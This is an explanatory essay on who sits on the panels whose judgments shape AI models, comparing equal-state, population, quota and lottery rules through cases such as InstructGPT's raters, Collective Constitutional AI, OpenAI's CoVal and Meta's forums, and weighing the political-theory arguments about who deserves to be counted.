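# Who counts in AI value panels: equal states, population, quotas and lotteries compared

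## What is a value elicitation panel, and which choices decide its make-up?

A value elicitation panel is the group of people whose judgments about good behaviour a developer collects to shape an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most such models are large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from very large collections of writing and that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This first stage of training doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about a religious dispute or a quarrel with their parents, so developers ask people to judge. Panel members are also called annotators, labelers or participants. Some compare two answers and mark the better one, and others propose principles and vote on them. A panel's make-up includes how many members come from each country, how many are over sixty, and how much each member's judgment counts.

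Somebody decides a panel's make-up, openly or by default. A developer could give every country the same number of seats, share seats out by population, set quotas for categories of people, or draw lots. These four rules answer different questions, so they are not simply alternatives to one another.

### From one comparison to a changed model

Preference training means adjusting a model so that it gives the answers people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can respond to questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

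Suppose a user writes that their parents want them to turn down a job abroad and stay close to home. The model produces two answers. Answer A encourages the user to take the job, and answer B focuses on what grown children owe their parents. A rater (a panel member who scores or compares answers, usually alone) reads both and picks B. Some early projects let raters grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each grade to a plain choice before training. The remaining record contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. B may be incorrect or even bad, because the rater only had to prefer it to A.

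If several raters judge the same pair, someone has to merge their choices, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this merging as a separate step.

The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number instead of text. The standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

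P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The original model then writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (a family of methods for learning from rewards) adjusts the original model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

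At this last stage no human has to read the answers. If raters keep preferring answers like B, the reward model may also give higher scores to answers that defer to parents in conversations no rater saw, such as those about marriage or care homes. A fairly small number of raters can therefore influence many conversations.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly using the same chosen and rejected answers. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert points out that standard DPO gives every pair equal weight. A panel rater who supplies 300 pairs therefore has roughly ten times the influence of one who supplies 30, unless someone corrects for it.

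### From one public statement to a constitution

A constitution here is a written list of principles that developers use to train or grade a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. A grader model then compares two answers against a principle from the list and picks the one that fits it better. Developers train the model on these picks as they would on a human rater's. Human judgment enters through the wording of the principles, which Anthropic's own employees had written for its models.

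In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, let outsiders do the drafting. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to use Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

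Three of the statements that won enough agreement to stay in concerned disability. One was that AI should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities", another that it should be accessible, and the third that it should be understanding. The researchers merged them into a single sentence, then reworded it as an instruction that begins "Choose the response that is most" and lists all four qualities. It became one of 75 principles that a grader model used during training to choose one answer from each pair.

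The votes decided only which statements were included. Huang and colleagues considered having each principle come up in training in proportion to its support but decided against it, so a principle that nearly everyone backed carried the same weight as one that barely passed. Merging duplicates also turned three people's separate wishes for accessibility into one line. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and the company's staff were unsure they had struck the right balance.

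Constitutions have changed since then. Lambert describes Anthropic's current one as a fuller text that explains the reasoning behind its principles. It is less obvious how votes on single statements would inform such a document.

### Raters and deliberators

A rater judges concrete answers, usually alone and under the developer's instructions. A deliberator discusses questions with other panel members before judging, and may change their mind after hearing others' reasons. Huang and colleagues connect these roles with different schools of democratic thought. Social choice theory studies how to add up preferences, while deliberative theory emphasizes argument.

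The Polis participants fit neither description neatly. Anthropic called the exercise an online deliberation process, but people read and voted on each other's statements without talking to one another, and Huang and colleagues list real deliberation among the improvements they want. A thousand raters can work in parallel, but a discussion needs groups small enough for members to hear each other. Seats on a deliberating panel are therefore likely to be scarcer, which makes the rule for dividing them more important.

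### Five choices behind any panel

People who call a panel "representative" may have any of five decisions in mind.

**Which population should the panel represent?** Anthropic considered recruiting through social media advertisements, its own networks, or affinity groups such as Black in AI, but settled on US adults as a manageable first step. It then narrowed the population further by screening for people who had both read about and discussed generative AI, because participants in pilot runs without that filter had submitted confused, off-topic statements.

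**How many seats does each country or group get?** The available data can settle part of this choice before anyone discusses it. The sample in the Anthropic project was meant to match US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's tools did not track it.

**How does the organiser pick the individuals?** The organiser draws from a pool of people willing and able to serve, which can differ considerably from the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew 145 people by lottery from those who had rated an existing set of conversations. They set quotas on seven attributes, including age, religion and education, to match US adults. They did not filter by place of residence, so the panel had a US demographic profile but included raters from outside the United States.

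**How heavily does each person's judgment count?** Sana and colleagues compared two ways of using their lottery. One trains only on comparisons from the 145 people drawn. The other keeps every rater and weights each by their inclusion probability, the chance that the lottery would have selected them, so someone with a 60% chance counts three times as much as someone with a 20% chance. They proved that the second training objective equals the average of the first over all possible draws. A developer unhappy with the make-up of its pool can therefore reweight the raters instead of replacing them, provided the pool contains enough of the people it needs. Both versions also divide each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons they made, so that raters don't gain influence by making more comparisons.

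The developer decides how to turn the panel's separate judgments into one result. It can put them all into a single tally, or have each country or group reach a verdict first and then combine those verdicts.

### What each of the four rules settles

Under an equal-state rule, every country gets the same number of seats or the same weight. Under a population rule, a country's seats or weight are proportional to its population. A stratified quota fixes a number or range of seats for each category of people, such as an age band or a region. Sortition fills seats by lottery from the pool, usually subject to quotas.

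| Rule | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-state rule | Seats or weight per country | Which individuals serve |
| Population rule | Seats or weight per country | Which individuals serve |
| Stratified quota | Seats per category of people | Which individuals serve within each category |
| Sortition | Which individuals serve | Seats per country or category |

None of the four methods determines which population the panel should represent or how the judgments are combined. Only the equal-state and population rules are alternatives for the same decision.

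An invented panel has 100 seats for three countries: Large, with 900 million inhabitants; Middle, with 90 million; and Small, with 10 million. A population rule gives them 90, 9 and 1 seats. An equal-state rule gives them 33 each, and someone has to decide who gets the remaining seat. If it goes to Large, the split is 34, 33 and 33.

Either panel can then use quotas and a lottery. The organisers might require that about half of each country's members be women and draw names at random within that limit. The rules conflict when a country has very few seats. A gender quota works well enough with 33 seats but cannot work with the single seat Small gets under the population rule.

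### Pooled and two-stage counts

A pooled count combines all individual judgments in one step. In a two-stage count, each country or group first reaches one verdict, and a second step combines the verdicts.

The same panel can produce opposite results depending on how its votes are counted. Suppose the panel of 34, 33 and 33 votes on the question about the job abroad. All 34 members from Large prefer answer A, while Middle and Small each split 17 to 16 in favour of B. A wins 66 to 34 if all the votes are pooled, but B wins by two countries to one if each country casts one vote according to its own majority. This two-stage count would give the three countries equal power even if the seats were split 90, 9 and 1, which would largely cancel the population rule used to allot them.

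A two-stage count can use groups other than countries. In the Anthropic project, Huang and colleagues used software to sort participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups. They estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares, a measure they call group-aware consensus. The effective threshold for including a statement in the constitution was a product of 0.723. Because no share can exceed 1, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed.

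In an invented example, one group has 800 members and the other has 200. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one has 88% support overall, but it scores 0.57 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall, but it scores 0.74 and passes. Group size doesn't affect the score, so the measure treats opinion groups much as an equal-state rule treats countries. Two of the statements that failed for lack of agreement across groups were near opposites, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

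*Community Models*, the Collective Intelligence Project's later framework for communities that want to write their own constitution, keeps this method and contrasts it with simple majority rule, under which 51% can overrule 49%. However, the method also means a small group can block a statement most people want.

Ordinary preference training usually has no such first stage. Developers put all the comparisons into one dataset and use it to train a reward model or run DPO. Coyne notes that designers can add intermediate steps or group weights before the final count, for example when a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences. In Coyne's account, whether they should depends on the annotators' role. If annotators apply the developer's own standards to new cases, there is little reason to weight by group. The case for weighting is stronger if they supply evidence about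 what a community thinks, or if they hold some authority as its representatives.

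## Who supplies the judgments today?

No panel that developers have documented divides its seats among the world's countries equally or by population. The fullest records describe small groups of paid raters from 2022. Developers now publish much less about the people they pay, although far more people use the resulting models. They are more open about public exercises, but company staff decide what to do with the answers.

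### Two groups of paid raters from 2022

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they were hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells data labelling. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Seven other nationalities each made up about 5%, or one person.

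The table compares four of these shares with the shares the two country rules would produce if they divided the same seats among the survey's ten nationalities. The population column uses rounded 2022 figures.

| Nationality | Share of respondents | Equal-state rule | Population rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| American | 17% | 10% | 14% |
| Indian | 5% | 10% | 60% |

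The American share is close to what the population rule would give, while India has about a twelfth of what it would get under that rule. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have aimed for either result. The split probably reflects where the two companies could find freelancers who wrote good English and accepted the pay.

Ouyang and colleagues then screened the applicants. They labelled a set of texts and favoured applicants whose labels matched theirs, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. They also graded the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. This screening suits raters who only apply the developer's standards, but it cannot distinguish a careless applicant from a careful one with different values. The researchers acknowledged that their contractors did not represent everyone the models would affect.

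Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's early data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mainly from workers based in the United States, and 68% of the core group they surveyed were white. They selected workers partly by spot-checking their writing, and did not filter them by agreement with the researchers. When they later measured that agreement, it averaged only about 63%.

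OpenAI's raters came from at least ten countries, but they had to judge much as the researchers did. Anthropic's raters could disagree with the researchers, though they all lived in one country. A table of nationalities would make OpenAI's raters look more diverse, but their judgments may not have been.

### What developers disclose about paid raters now

The equivalent documents from 2025 are much vaguer. Developers release a new model with a system card, which describes how they trained and tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources of training data. In describing its o3 model, OpenAI mentions information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Neither passage names a vendor, a country or a rate of pay.

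Other developers are similar. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for answers to ten questions. One question was how developers hired, selected and prepared their annotators, and whether they tried to match particular demographics. Developers mostly explained the task, such as comparing two answers, and gave limited detail on how they chose and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. For the first version of Claude, Chalkidis had to use Anthropic's 2022 research papers because the company had published nothing else about it.

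The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this gap. Each year a team led from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies on 100 pass-or-fail indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41. That was 17 points lower than the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The fall may be partly due to a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and several others were stricter.

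The total score is a poor guide to who the raters are. Three of the 100 indicators deal with data labour:

- **Sources:** the five largest sources of new human-made data, such as an in-house team or a named vendor.
- **Instructions:** what the developer tells each source to do.
- **Labour practices:** how the workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have.

OpenAI's total was 35, not far below the average, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives it zero on all three indicators. These belong to a group of 12 on data acquisition. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on the whole group, so they must also have failed all three. IBM passed all 12. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, passed 11, so it must have met at least two of the three. The average score on the 12 was 31%.

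A company can also earn credit in this group without identifying anyone. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires data, citing the same system-card passage that mentions contractors.

Even a developer that passed Stanford CRFM's criterion on labour practices would not have to disclose how a panel divides its seats. The criterion asks for workers' pay, a description of their protections and any country where at least 25% of them live. At most four countries can reach that threshold. The largest nationality groups among the InstructGPT respondents made up 22% each, so if all the respondents had lived in their countries of nationality, OpenAI could have passed without naming any country. A developer also passes if it discloses that it does not know its vendors' labour practices.

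*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had already listed data labour among the areas where most or all developers stayed opaque through the first two editions. Some of the progress in 2024 came from companies clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. That is informative, but it leaves no panel to describe.

Academic researchers disclose more, but often omit the details that matter here. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at major conferences and in a journal on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. The researchers used a language model to extract information about the tasks.

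| Detail | Share of tasks reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

In the first figure, a paper counts as reporting recruitment if it places its annotators in a broad category, such as crowdworkers or the paper's own authors, even if it doesn't say where they lived. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded country of residence separately, along with age, gender and political orientation. They checked 72 tasks by hand to test the language model and found no report of political orientation in any of them. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech and bias reported recruitment and language slightly more often, but fewer than 35% of them said whether annotators were native speakers.

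These percentages are approximate. The model matched the hand-checked labels roughly 80% of the time overall, about as often as human annotators agreed with each other, but only 59% of the time on the recruitment category. The sample also favours papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting across the field may be worse.

Tasks in which people judged a model's output had less documentation than tasks that built a dataset. A reporting checklist that the field introduced in 2022 produced no clear jump in documentation. But fuller records are feasible. PRISM, an academic collection of conversations rated by people in many countries, includes background details for each rater.

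### OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people

Public exercises are better documented. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the rulebook for how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI doesn't say what channel it used to recruit them.

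About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, or roughly 330 seats. An equal-state rule would have given each of the 19 countries about 53 seats. A population rule would have given the United States at most 150, and India, also on the list, more than four times as many as the United States. OpenAI also notes that its participants originally came from more than 50 countries, so anyone applying a country rule would have to decide whether a Kenyan living in London takes a British seat or a Kenyan one.

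Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average like this barely reflects the views of small national groups. Suppose 20 of 1,000 equally active participants lived in one country and disagreed with the Model Spec every time, while everyone else agreed 80% of the time. Overall agreement would fall only to 78.4%. OpenAI deliberately focused on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreement between groups for later research.

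The exercise changed the rulebook. Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers weighed public preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had not seen, such as large-scale political manipulation. Public input was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

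### CoVal: the same people, counted in two ways

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built from the same exercise. They wanted to record why people preferred one answer to another. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and they could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with around 17 participants per prompt.

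If OpenAI assigned prompts without regard to country, five or six of the 17 people judging a typical prompt lived in the United States. A country with 20 participants would have had one person judging roughly every third prompt. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and Senegal is not among the countries that OpenAI names.

The researchers published two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria and gives each one a weight:

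weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Because of the fourth root, each extra rater adds less weight than the last. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at +8 on average gets a weight of 16. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so one person who writes a criterion and rates it +8 gives it a weight of 8, half the influence of the other 16 people combined. The formula therefore strongly favors participants who write their own criteria, whatever country they live in.

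The core version instead keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in their pool. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion is that the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as equally legitimate. Public opinion on that differs greatly between countries, so a panel with a different mix of countries might well have produced a different list.

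The team did test whether the scores worked for other people. They recruited 297 newcomers from 31 countries and brought back 685 of the original participants. In both groups, the answer with the higher CoVal score was also the one that people preferred a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is some evidence that the criteria travel, but I would not lean on it for any particular country, 

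because 297 people across 31 countries comes to fewer than ten per country. All three answers that people ranked were also versions of the original crowd's favourite. Someone with very different values may have had no answer they liked.

Researchers have so far used CoVal to measure models. Hitzig and colleagues used it to score five models in the GPT-5 family and described the results as a diagnosis, since a higher score only means that a model agrees more closely with this particular crowd.

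### Meta's forums and Anthropic's interviews

Meta's Community Forums are the main example of deliberation at this scale. Meta ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which polls people, has them discuss a topic in small groups online, and then polls them again. The 2023 forum on generative AI had about 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A later forum included people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

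The organisers recruited a separate sample in each country, intended to resemble that country's population. Meta's earlier choice of countries was the decisive step. In 2023 the chosen countries received close to 400 seats each on average, and every other country received none. The forums were advisory. They produced before-and-after opinion polls, which Meta could use as it saw fit. Participants did not vote on a rulebook or rate answers for training.

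Anthropic sought a broader range of participants for *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026). It invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears, and nearly 81,000 did. They lived in 159 countries and used 70 languages, so language was much less of a barrier than in OpenAI's survey. However, participants needed a Claude account, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, home to about a sixth of the world's people. Each country's share of participants depended roughly on how many residents used Claude and chose to respond. The interviews produced themes and quotations, which a developer would still have to translate into principles or comparisons before using them to change a model.

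### How filters divide the seats

In most of these cases the country split came from a series of filters. Each had a practical purpose, such as avoiding translation costs or weeding out careless work. If everyone who gets through the filters is equally likely to join, the result is:

a country's seats = total seats × (people in that country who pass every filter) / (people in all countries who pass every filter)

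The three invented countries from the first section, Large, Middle and Small, show how quickly this departs from both country rules. Each percentage is also invented and applies to the people left after the row above.

| | Large | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 900 million | 90 million | 10 million |
| Read the panel's language | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Use the platform | 20% | 50% | 80% |
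| Pass the screening | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Remaining pool | 7.2 million | 16.2 million | 5.0 million |
| Seats out of 100 | 25 | 57 | 18 |

Middle ends up with a majority that nobody chose to give it, whereas a population rule would give it 9 seats and an equal-state rule about 33.

If the organiser translated the materials and the other percentages stayed the same, Large would rise from 25 seats to 69. Dropping the screening instead would raise it only to 34. If the vendor recruits only in Middle, Middle gets all 100 seats whatever the other filters, much as the United States did in Anthropic's early data.

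The filters also affect which people within a country serve. A developer could reserve 90 seats for Large and still fill them all from the tenth of the country's people who read the panel's language. Those people are probably richer and better educated than the rest of the population.

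## What gives someone a claim to be counted?

A panel may have many Filipino members because its vendor recruits in Manila, but that doesn't show that Filipinos deserve more seats than Indians. To justify how it divides seats, a developer has to say why anyone's judgment should count, and different reasons lead to different rules.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Who has a claim to be counted depends partly on what the developer wants from its raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles, called extension, evidence and authority, and each requires different people.

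In the extension role, raters apply the developer's own views to cases it has no time to judge. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In this role, the developer should choose raters who judge as it would, it can overrule them freely, and nobody outside the company has a claim to be on the panel.

In the evidence role, raters tell the developer something it doesn't know. Sometimes that is a fact, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine. Raters' competence and independence then matter more than whether they resemble any population. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, shows why. If each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one rater, the majority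 is right only 60% of the time. If they judge independently but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The mix of people matters more for other kinds of evidence. A developer that wants to know what a community finds offensive should normally sample its members in proportion to the community's makeup. Looking for ways that answers could hurt people requires a wide range of members, since people often notice harms in their own situation that outsiders miss. A panel looking for harms to deaf users needs several deaf members, even if deaf people are a small share of the population.

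In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees with them. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and says they must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer must agree to be bound by them. Representativeness matters most in this role because nobody elected the raters and they need no special knowledge, so their only claim to decide is that they resemble the public.

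Few public exercises meet the condition about being bound. OpenAI's survey and Meta's forums gathered public opinion but left authority with the companies. Coyne warns that a developer can appear to share responsibility for harmful answers by advertising a panel's independence, even though it has given up very little control.

One developer may need all three roles. Coyne would let the company decide a chatbot's tone, rely on evidence for drug doses, and ask a panel with authority whether the model should take a stance on a political controversy.

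### Deciding who decides

A panel's authority depends on the public it represents, and someone has to decide which public that is. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) identifies three decisions in any attempt to build society's values into an AI system: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Surveys and ratings are forms of measurement, while pooled and two-stage counts are forms of aggregation.

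Designers can't leave it to the process to decide who counts, because the process needs participants before it can start. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the problem looks insoluble only if democracy is just a procedure. Democracy also rests on values such as equality, which can guide the choice of who takes part.

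Giving seats to whoever has the best moral judgment wouldn't be enough, for reasons Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. They might already agree on some for different reasons, choose them without knowing their own place in society, or endorse them through discussion and voting. He asks whether such a vote should represent individuals or states, but leaves the question open.

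### The equality of states

The case for giving every country the same say runs roughly as follows:

1. A people with shared institutions and priorities is entitled to govern itself.
2. That entitlement doesn't grow with population. Iceland has as much right to govern itself as India.
3. A model used worldwide influences matters that each people would otherwise settle for itself, such as how children learn about religion.
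4. Each people should therefore have an equal say over the model.

Song supports the first premise by arguing that states protect the rights that make political equality real, foster the solidarity that helps people listen and compromise, and connect representatives to identifiable constituents. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) summarise a further argument from the political theorist Anna Stilz that outsiders with a vote can undermine a group's ability to live by its own priorities. These arguments support self-government within a country, but they don't by themselves show that countries should have equal votes in a common decision.

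That gap is the argument's main weakness. If Icelanders are entitled to govern Iceland, the natural remedy is an Icelandic version of the model. It is much less clear why they should have as much influence as Indians over the version Indians use.

A defender of equal votes can reply that separate versions may not be possible. Gabriel points out that advanced AI, like the internet, may keep features of its common design however much governments adapt it locally. When one rule has to serve everyone, equal votes stop large peoples from absorbing small ones. Baum notes that the United States gave every state two senators for much the same reason. This reply is reasonable for features that a developer can't vary by country, but weak for the rest.

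An equal-state panel also needs a way to decide who speaks for each state. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how people there use AI. The panel can seat ordinary residents instead of officials, but its designers then have to explain why a resident of a small country should count for more than a resident of a large one.

### The equality of persons

This argument starts from individuals instead:

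1. No person is worth more than another.
2. A decision made for many people should give each person's judgment equal weight.
3. People don't choose where they are born, so the size of their country shouldn't change that weight.
4. Seats should therefore follow population.

Song accepts the first premise but resists the step to the second when the group is all of humanity. Every human being has equal moral worth, but political equality holds among people who decide things together. It requires some solidarity and real opportunities to influence the result, including time and information, which a worldwide electorate would struggle to provide. The objection is weaker against a panel, because an organiser can pay, brief and translate for a few hundred people, which nobody could do for eight billion.

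A harder problem is that a majority can outvote the same minority every time. In the invented example from the first section, Large holds 90 of the 100 seats under a population rule, so people in Small could lose on every question that divides the countries. One reply is to limit what any majority may decide. Gabriel suggests that human rights could serve as common ground, since people in different traditions endorse them for different reasons. But he observes that the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid certain acts and give little guidance beyond that. They would stop a panel from approving violence against a minority, but wouldn't help it decide how a chatbot should advise someone whose parents oppose a job abroad.

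Gabriel also considers the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. In the example, it gives some support to both rules. Equal seats would leave each resident of Large with about 38% of the average person's influence, while a population rule leaves nobody below the average. Someone who wanted to avoid having little influence would therefore choose the population rule, but a person more afraid of belonging to a group that always loses might want extra protection for Small.

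### Being affected by a model

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace a version of it to Roman law. The principle appeals to many democratic theorists because it doesn't assume that borders are in the right place.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, base the all affected principle on autonomy. People should be able to shape their own lives, so they should have a say in collective decisions that shape those lives. If that is right, someone with more at stake should have a vote that counts for more. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, and everyone loses what they care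 about most. If the person with the most at stake has more than half the weight on each proposal, all three pass.

On this view, a panel on how chatbots discuss blindness should give extra weight to blind people. In Angell and Huseby's version, people have a say only if the decision affects them, so anyone unaffected would get no seat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too vague to settle who belongs. If "affected" means that the decision actually changed someone's situation, the answer depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. If it means that the decision could have changed someone's situation, the group becomes enormous. Someone who buys a candy bar could have sent the money to a poor person in South Asia, so that person would need a say in the purchase. The philosopher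 Robert Goodin accepts this wide reading and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could affect them. His proposal seems excessive for a city council, but less so for an AI model with users on every continent.

"Having a say" is just as unclear. When pollution from the United States causes acid rain in Canada, Canada can negotiate a reduction or compensation without Canadians voting in American elections. People harmed by a model might likewise need a working complaints process more than a seat on the panel. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle that survives these objections: if a decision sets back people's important interests and they have no way to respond, something may be wrong, even if a vote isn't the remedy.

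A narrower alternative to the all-affected principle counts only people whom a decision coerces or places under a duty. A chatbot's rulebook does that to almost nobody, so this version would leave most panels empty. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that it works best as part of the all-affected principle.

Weighting by stakes might give rich people too much influence, since those with property in many places have many interests. Angell and Huseby reply that money doesn't measure the strength of an interest, and that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it. A poor community about to lose a site central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total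 voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. A panel could imitate this by giving each member 100 points to spread across questions. Members would then judge their own stakes, which seems safer than letting the developer judge them.

### Being a user or customer

Users see a model's answers every day and know where it fails. They also keep the service running with their money or data. The philosopher Laura Valentini, who lived in the United Kingdom without citizenship during the Brexit referendum, argues that she deserved some influence over it because she contributed to the country's shared institutions, and that being affected by the result was not enough on its own. Users could make a similar claim about a service they help sustain. According to Coyne, companies have an interest too, because a model's words reflect on its owner. On matters of style, a company may reasonably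 please its customers without asking anyone else.

If standing goes to users, they can enjoy a system's benefits while other people bear the harms. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers, who may prefer to travel fast when everyone else would be better off with less pollution. One study Baum cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. The people who use a system most can also gain the most influence over it. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, became obscene largely because a vocal minority kept engaging with it.

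Defenders of users' claim to be counted can limit it to choices that affect only the user, such as the length of an answer. The narrower claim is more convincing, but a developer can usually let each user set such things individually, so there is less need for a panel to decide them.

### Hard cases

Children have the same moral worth as adults, and decisions about AI may affect them for longer than anyone else. Elections still exclude them because they are thought to lack the capacity to judge. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and that leaving them out may bias the result, since younger people, for example, tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Parents can act as proxies on many questions, but perhaps not on how a chatbot should answer a teenager who is hiding something from them.

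Anyone dividing seats by population has to decide whether to count children, even if children don't serve. For example, suppose two countries each have 100 million people, with 45% of the population under 15 in one and 15% in the other. They get equal seats if everyone is counted, but if only people aged 15 and over are counted, the younger country gets 39% of their combined seats and the older one 61%.

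People without internet access have no claim as users, but they have a full claim if all persons count equally. A model may also affect them indirectly, for example if a clinic uses it to decide whom to treat first. Reaching them takes in-person interviews, and recording their preferences may not be enough. Gabriel draws on the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have lived with deprivation may learn to expect little. A panel that accurately records what they ask for could therefore carry their disadvantage into the model.

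For citizens of states that suppress dissent, treating states equally is not the same as treating people equally. Excluding these citizens punishes them for what their governments do, but including them risks counting the government's opinion many times over, which is the failure of independence in the Condorcet example. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that powerful actors could change a society's values before anyone measures them, or even change the society itself through fertility policy or genocide. Anonymous participation would help people who hide their views from the authorities, but it would do less for people who have only ever heard one side.

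Members of a diaspora may have a claim in two places. Song notes that the all-affected principle tends to favour long-term residents without citizenship over citizens who have moved away. By that reasoning, the previous section's Kenyan living in London would normally take a British seat. But they could have a stronger claim to a Kenyan seat if the question is how a model describes Kenyan politics, especially if they have family there. Which seat they take matters less if persons are counted equally, since they count once either way. It matters a great deal under an equal-state rule, because a person has far more weight in a small country's delegation than in a large one's.

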